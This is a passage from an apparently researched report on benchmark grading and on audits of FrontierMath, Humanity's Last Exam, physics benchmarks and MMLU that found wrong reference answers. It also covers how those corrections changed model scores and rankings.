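If the judge could overrule the reference answer, scores would depend on what the judge can solve, so it is safer to look for wrong reference answers separately. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and repair Humanity's Last Exam, lets its judge answer "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Uncertain", and treats the verdicts as evidence for further review rather than as final labels.

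### Choosing a grader

The choice depends on which errors matter most and on how much the benchmark can spend:

| | Rules | Model judge | Code first, then a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | Rare with exact comparison; more with a wide tolerance | 0.4% for AnswerAutoGrader; about 11% for Qwen3-14B on VerifyBench | None by AutoVerifier's code; the judge can still accept some |
| Correct answers rejected | Rare for integers in a fixed format; common for formulas | 1.5% for AnswerAutoGrader; 6% for Qwen3-14B on VerifyBench | Mostly difficult cases that reach the judge |
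| Cost | Almost nothing per response | One model call per response | About a third fewer calls with AutoVerifier, plus the cost of building the rules |
| Repeatability | Same verdict every time with fixed software and settings | Can change with the run, prompt or model | Fixed for the cases that code decides |

The judge will usually be less accurate in a hybrid than when it marks everything, because code handles the easy cases. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the language model was 91.2% accurate on all items but 89.6% accurate on those that the code left undecided. A benchmark that uses a hybrid should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on the cases that code leaves undecided.

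A program should check integer answers for an exact match, but extracting the answer from a response is harder. The rules in *KCSAT-ML* could extract an answer from only 74% of responses. A language model can instead extract the integer and pass it to the program for comparison. *Hinted Scaling Laws* avoids the problem for AIME questions by asking for a boxed answer, which a rule-based parser extracts and compares. It uses a model judge only for Humanity's Last Exam.

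For decimals with units, a program should convert the units and apply the question writer's tolerance. A judge is useful if the response leaves out the unit or writes it unusually. If the judge also compares the numbers, the reference answer should state the accepted range, because "a small margin" can mean something different for every question.

Symbolic answers benefit most from combining software with a language-model judge. Software can compare two formulas at several random values, which works even when the algebra is too difficult for the judge to follow reliably. When the software can't read a formula, the judge can either grade the answer itself or rewrite the formula so that the software can test it. If neither can decide, a specialist should read the response.

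## What audits after release found, and how scores changed

Wrong reference answers and grading mistakes both lower a model's score, and a simple formula gives their combined effect. Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's reference answers is wrong and that no response ever matches one of them. Suppose also that the grader rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model that can solve a share a of the questions then scores

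(1 − e) × a × (1 − f).

With e = 0.3, a = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%, although the model solves 90% of the questions. A model that solved every question would score 66.5%.

Such errors also narrow the gap between models' scores. A model that solves 80% of the questions would score 53%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to less than 7. The better model still scores higher if the grader rejects the same fraction f of both models' correct answers. If it rejects a larger fraction of one model's correct answers, perhaps because of how that model writes formulas, the ranking can change.

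If a fraction e of the reference answers are wrong and a model's answers don't match them, the model can score at most 1 − e. A score of 88% therefore means that at most 12% of the reference answers are wrong and unmatched.

In practice, models match some wrong reference answers. They may make the same mistake as the writer or have seen the benchmark in training. If a model matches a share m of the wrong answers, its score rises by e × m, which adds 3 points in the example if m = 0.1. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reviewed MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. It treats answers marked correct on faulty questions as possible evidence of memorisation.

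### FrontierMath version 2

Before the full audit of FrontierMath, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro by hand (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro deserved credit for both, and four other model configurations deserved credit for one or both. Two problems are worth about 4 percentage points on a test of 48 private problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 15, or 31%.

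On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in Tiers 1–4. It believed most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before correcting the scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The original size comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the changes from Epoch AI's changelog:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
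|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The final share is higher than the one-third flagged in May, so the human reviewers either found errors that the AI had missed or also counted less serious ones. It is also about eight times the benchmark makers' 2024 estimate of 1 in 20.

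The changelog lists the number of faulty problems but not the types of error. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Reviewers corrected 135 of the 147 faulty problems, so most errors were probably mistakes in a problem's text or answer rather than flaws in its basic idea. Tier 4 problems were harder to repair, and reviewers removed seven of the 19 faulty ones.

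All the models' scores rose in version 2, but their ranking stayed similar. In June, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. With the same ability, it would have scored about 50% and 55% on version 1 if it had received no credit for the faulty problems. These are rough lower limits, because a problem can have an error in its text but the right stored answer. GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on Tier 4 is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 88%, because the difference reflects both better models and corrected problems.

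The newer scores are also evidence about whether the corrected answers are right. Fable 5's results mean that at most 13% of the reference answers in Tiers 1–3 are both wrong and different from the model's own answers. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 98% on Tier 4 would lower the limit there to 2%, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI had access to many of the solutions. However, GPT-5.2 Pro had earlier solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so its results gave no sign that access had helped.

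### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit called *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Ansari and colleagues cite it as evidence that some reference answers are incorrect. The exam's organisers did their own review, which also covered health questions, and put the share of disputed answers at about 18%.

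Phan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the rule for flagging a question. Their figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough, which they consider close to FutureHouse's approach. The rule therefore accounts for about 7 of the 12 points between the two estimates.

Phan and colleagues also argue that some questions draw on direct research experience, which the standard literature may not confirm. They announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that will change in response to such discussions.

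The largest audit so far is *HLE-Verified*, by researchers at Alibaba, including members of its Qwen model team. Outside experts checked each question, reference answer and rationale. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the reference answer. Internal reviewers then decided whether to keep the question unchanged. If a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose between them or combined them.

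| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% includes questions whose reference answers may be correct. The reviewers lacked the evidence or expertise to judge the 689 uncertain questions, and many revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. Changes to the wording or reference answer can affect scores, and about 26% of the text-only questions had such a change. This estimate comes from dividing GPT-5.2's gain on all text-only questions (9.95 points) by its gain on the changed ones (38.0 points). The same calculation for the other six models in the results gives between 24% and 29%.

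| Model | All text-only questions | Changed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

The models' ranking on all questions stayed the same. Qwen3-Max gained about as much as the other models, so the table shows no sign that the researchers favoured their own company's model.

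After correction, the models did better on the changed questions than on the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions and about 24% on the others, while GPT-5.2 scored 52% and about 40%. The difficulty filter could explain this, because a question with a wrong reference answer passes the filter even if it is easy. Another possible reason is that the unchanged questions include most of the uncertain ones, whose reference answers may still be wrong. The corrections may also be biased towards the models' answers, since the reviewers used those answers as evidence.

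One correction shows how hard it can be to settle a dispute. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate in speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that a target model accepts or rejects, when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because the software for the two jobs rounds numbers slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1. The algorithm accepts a token with probability min(1, P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the target and draft models assign to it, and here they are equal. The auditors are right about the algorithm, but an engineer who has measured the rate could defend the original answer. The question should specify whether it means the theoretical rate or the measured one.

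### Six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published a Yale-led audit of six physics benchmarks, including HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory. The auditors classified 308 cases, corrected or removed faulty questions, and then remeasured the models. The table shows the errors they found and GPT-5.6-Sol's scores.

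| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | |

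The model was at fault in only 6% of the cases, but this isn't its error rate on physics questions, because auditors examined only rejected answers on the first four benchmarks. The totals also depend on which benchmarks the audit included. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use rule-based graders, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors.

A simple check would have caught some of the benchmark errors. An HLE-Physics question describes four stars that appear equally far apart to one observer. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. If θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4, and so on, the task is to find

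(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄).

By special relativity, the ratio equals (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃), which is 1/(1 + √2/2), or 2 − √2. GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer but got no credit, because the reference answer was −√2. The ratio can't be negative, since a cosine is never greater than 1. The reviewer found that the reference solution had the right algebra but a mistake in the final arithmetic.

Other questions can't be answered. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three answers to choose from, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that there wasn't enough information, and the grader marked this wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

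PHYBench also shows how a grader can distort a ranking. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, Fable 5's from 39.5% to 87.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 46.5% to 89.9%. Solving the score formula for f suggests that the original grader rejected about 66% of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct answers but only about 41% of Gemini's. The grader caused almost all of the original 20-point gap between these two models.

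After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 retained questions. One of these required adding three symmetry factors from a particle physics calculation, and the correct answer was 192. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead.

### Checking the corrected physics scores

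The higher HLE-Physics score comes mainly from removing questions. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score was equivalent to 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If the auditors had removed 86 questions that it always failed and changed nothing else, the score would have been 95.5/116, or 82%. The remeasured score was 78.7%, so removing questions could explain the rise without any improvement in grading.

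Removing the 86 questions is justified if they were defective. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved questions whose reference answers were wrong, so the removed questions weren't just ones it couldn't solve. But reviewers didn't always agree about the cause of a rejection. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics cases, and in 13 of these, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. If all 13 questions were sound and the model always failed them, adding them back would lower its score from 79% to about 71%, still far above the original 47%.

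The audit also did not review any question that GPT-5.6-Sol had answered acceptably within five attempts, which accounts for 104 of the 116 retained questions. Some of these may have wrong reference answers that the model happened to match, so the count of 86 flawed questions is a minimum if the reviewers' labels are right. That is 43% of the 202 text-only questions. Yeadon and colleagues found a much lower share, 16 of 99, but Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions.

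CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them. They repaired 29 and removed only one, and the same kind of grader produced the scores before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28. The gains therefore come almost entirely from changes to the questions and reference answers. However, only one expert reviewed each question, and some repairs required judgment. In one question about a model of magnetism, the expert added missing assumptions and changed the reference answer from "a, c" to "a, b, c".

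Among the expert-written benchmarks, CritPt's score rose the most, but the cause of the rise is harder to determine. The original score of 32.3% came from Artificial Analysis and covered 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues had experts for only 56 of these. They repaired 19, including the honeycomb challenge with the missing energy scale, and removed two.

The choice of challenges can't explain most of the rise. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges equals 22.6 solved challenges. Even if all the solved challenges were among the 56 audited ones, the score on that subset would have been only 40%. In the auditors' evaluation, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges before any repairs. The repairs and the two removals then raised the score by 5 points. So at least 42 points must come from other differences, such as the reference answers, the grader or the way the model ran.

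Tool access may have been one of these differences. In the auditors' runs, GPT-5.6-Sol worked in Codex, a coding agent, with tools enabled. The original score came from a separate evaluation, which may have allowed fewer tools. Tools more than doubled GPT-5's score on CritPt. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the auditors' runs and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, so tools can't be the main reason for that increase.

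A more serious concern is the reference answers, which the auditors derived themselves because CritPt's official solutions are private. A single specialist worked on each challenge and could use AI tools, but had to verify the result independently. If a specialist missed a mistake in an AI-assisted derivation, GPT-5.6-Sol might make the same mistake and get credit for it.

The auditors could test this by submitting their own answers to CritPt's grading server. The server reports only a total score, but that would show how many of their answers match the official ones. If most matched, the original low scores would have to come mainly from the grader, answer extraction or how the models ran. If few matched, specialists would need to compare the two sets of solutions.

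Separate evidence supports the high scores. Ansari and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on CritPt after Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements. Anthropic was testing its own model, but it used a different set of corrections from the auditors'. Leading models' results on CritPt v2 are also more consistent with the auditors' scores than with the original ones.

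If the auditors' reference answers are right, scores on the full benchmark are still moderately uncertain. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on 54 challenges, equivalent to solving about 47 of them. If it failed the other 16, it would still score 67.5% on the full set of 70.

### Model agreement as an error detector

Checking every question takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with those on which several models agree with one another but not with the reference answer. Yue and Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used this method on 5,406 MMLU questions, with 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the reference answer. The reference answer was wrong in 63 cases, and the other six remained unresolved.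 The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63.

*PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to exam problems for physics doctoral students. AI agents solved each problem without seeing the reference answer, then other agents compared the solutions with the references and reviewed proposed changes. The audit corrected reference answers in 245 of the 1,034 problems in the final set. In one, a maximum voltage given as 9.2 × 10³ volts should have been 9.1 × 10³. The difference is just over 1%, so a model with the correct answer could have been marked wrong under the benchmark's 1% tolerance.

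Zhao and colleagues then used two Qwen models to look for remaining errors. Both models disagreed with the reference answer on 301 questions, and on 168 of these they gave the same answer as each other. Independent derivations for 157 of the 168 revealed eight possible errors, and a second check confirmed six. A shared answer that differed from the reference therefore indicated a real error in about 4% of the cases checked, compared with at least 91% for MMLU.

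Much of the gap comes from differences in how many errors there were to find and how often models make the same mistake. The following example uses invented numbers that roughly resemble the two studies. Twelve strong models all find the right answer to 40% of the questions with wrong reference answers, and all make the same mistake on 0.1% of the questions with correct ones. For two similar models, the figures are 60% and 5%. The table shows the share of flagged questions whose reference answers are actually wrong.

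| Models | 50 wrong answers per 1,000 | 5 wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve strong models | 95% (20 of 21 flags) | 67% (2 of 3 flags) |
| Two similar models | 39% (30 of 78 flags) | 6% (3 of 53 flags) |

MMLU resembles the top left cell because Yue and Vance used many strong models on a test that still had plenty of errors, including some that an earlier expert review had identified. PHYSICS resembles the bottom right cell because the main audit had already corrected most of the wrong answers and the two models came from the same family.

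The two studies also counted different things. Zhao and colleagues kept the original reference answer when a dispute concerned interpretation, conventions or approximation. Some of the 151 other answers may therefore have been debatable, so the models weren't necessarily wrong about all of them.

Models share mistakes far more often than independent solvers would. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Chance agreement is much rarer with exact numerical answers than with multiple choice, but models can still share mistakes. One FrontierMath author thinks models fail his Tier 4 problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying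 to prove it. Several models that make this assumption could agree on a wrong number.

Agreement is also less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions for which all eight candidate answers agreed. Judged by the stored answers, 13% of these unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79% were wrong on the much harder MedXpertQA. Telling the models to argue against their shared answer changed none of the 746 verdicts tested. Giving them documents with counter-evidence changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of the right ones, so outside evidence can help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

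Results from other multiple-choice tests are mixed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option that was marked wrong, and six of these had a wrong stored answer or more than one correct option. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 94 medical questions on which none of 12 models gave the stored answer and at least eight agreed on a different one. A model-based audit found a fault in 59 of them (63%).

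Yue and Vance's method flags an answer only when all 12 of its models object to it. This keeps false alarms rare, but one dissenting model is enough to hide an error. The method missed 51 of the 85 MMLU answers that the earlier expert review had corrected. On research-level questions, models will agree on the right answer even less often.

Auditors can find more faults by reviewing every question that all models miss, whether or not the models agree on an answer. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the questions that five leading models had all missed and removed another 75, many more than the earlier search for agreement had found. Of these, 27 had wrong reference answers, 27 were ambiguous, 11 were hard to grade fairly and 10 had other defects. The pattern was similar in an image evaluation in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). For 13% of all questions, at most three of ten people had given the official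 answer. Among the questions that every model failed, the share was 53%.

### When corrections favour a model

An audit that starts from one model's failures can unfairly raise that model's score. Suppose a benchmark has 80 clear questions and 20 that can be read in two equally reasonable ways. Models A and B solve every question correctly under the reading they choose, and each chooses the reading the writer intended on 10 of the 20 ambiguous questions. Both score 90%.

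Auditors now review A's ten failures, correctly find all ten questions ambiguous and remove them, so A scores 90 out of 90. The remaining set still contains ten ambiguous questions on which A's answer happened to match the writer's reading. If B's readings are independent of A's, B matches the writer on only about five of these and scores 85 out of 90, or 94%. A now leads by almost six percentage points, although the two models are equally good.

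This could have happened in the physics audit. On four benchmarks, auditors examined only GPT-5.6-Sol's rejected answers. Of the three main models, GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on two of these benchmarks before the audit and on all four afterwards. On HLE-Physics, its lead over Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points. But it also led on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, where experts reviewed questions regardless of its answers, so its lead can't come only from how questions were chosen for review.

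Removing questions that several leading models miss raises all of those models' scores. Zhao and colleagues' set had 1,109 problems before they removed the 75. For any of the five models that had failed all 75, the removal alone would raise a score of 84% to 90%. The increase is fair where the reference answers were wrong, but weaker models may have failed other ambiguous problems that nobody reviewed.

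AI models that help audit a benchmark may later be tested on it. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped with the PHYSICS audit, and GPT-6 Astra then ranked first with 90.4%. If it had introduced its own mistakes into the reference answers, repeating them would have been marked correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which didn't help with the audit, scored 88.2%, so any advantage was probably small unless the models tend to make the same mistakes.

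In *From Small to Large*, the auditing model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't see the tested models' answers and had to choose its own answer before judging the stored one. As further safeguards, the researchers mixed in 60 questions that all the tested models had solved and required a second reviewer to defend the stored answer against each objection. Of 136 objections, 125 survived. Removing the questions with surviving objections raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied.

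Human auditors could take similar precautions by deriving an answer before they see a model's response and by checking a random sample of the questions the model got right. On HLE-Physics, for example, they could start with a random 50 of the 104 questions that the audit skipped because GPT-5.6-Sol's answers were accepted. If five of the 50 were defective, about ten of the 104 probably would be, and the auditors would have reason to check the rest.
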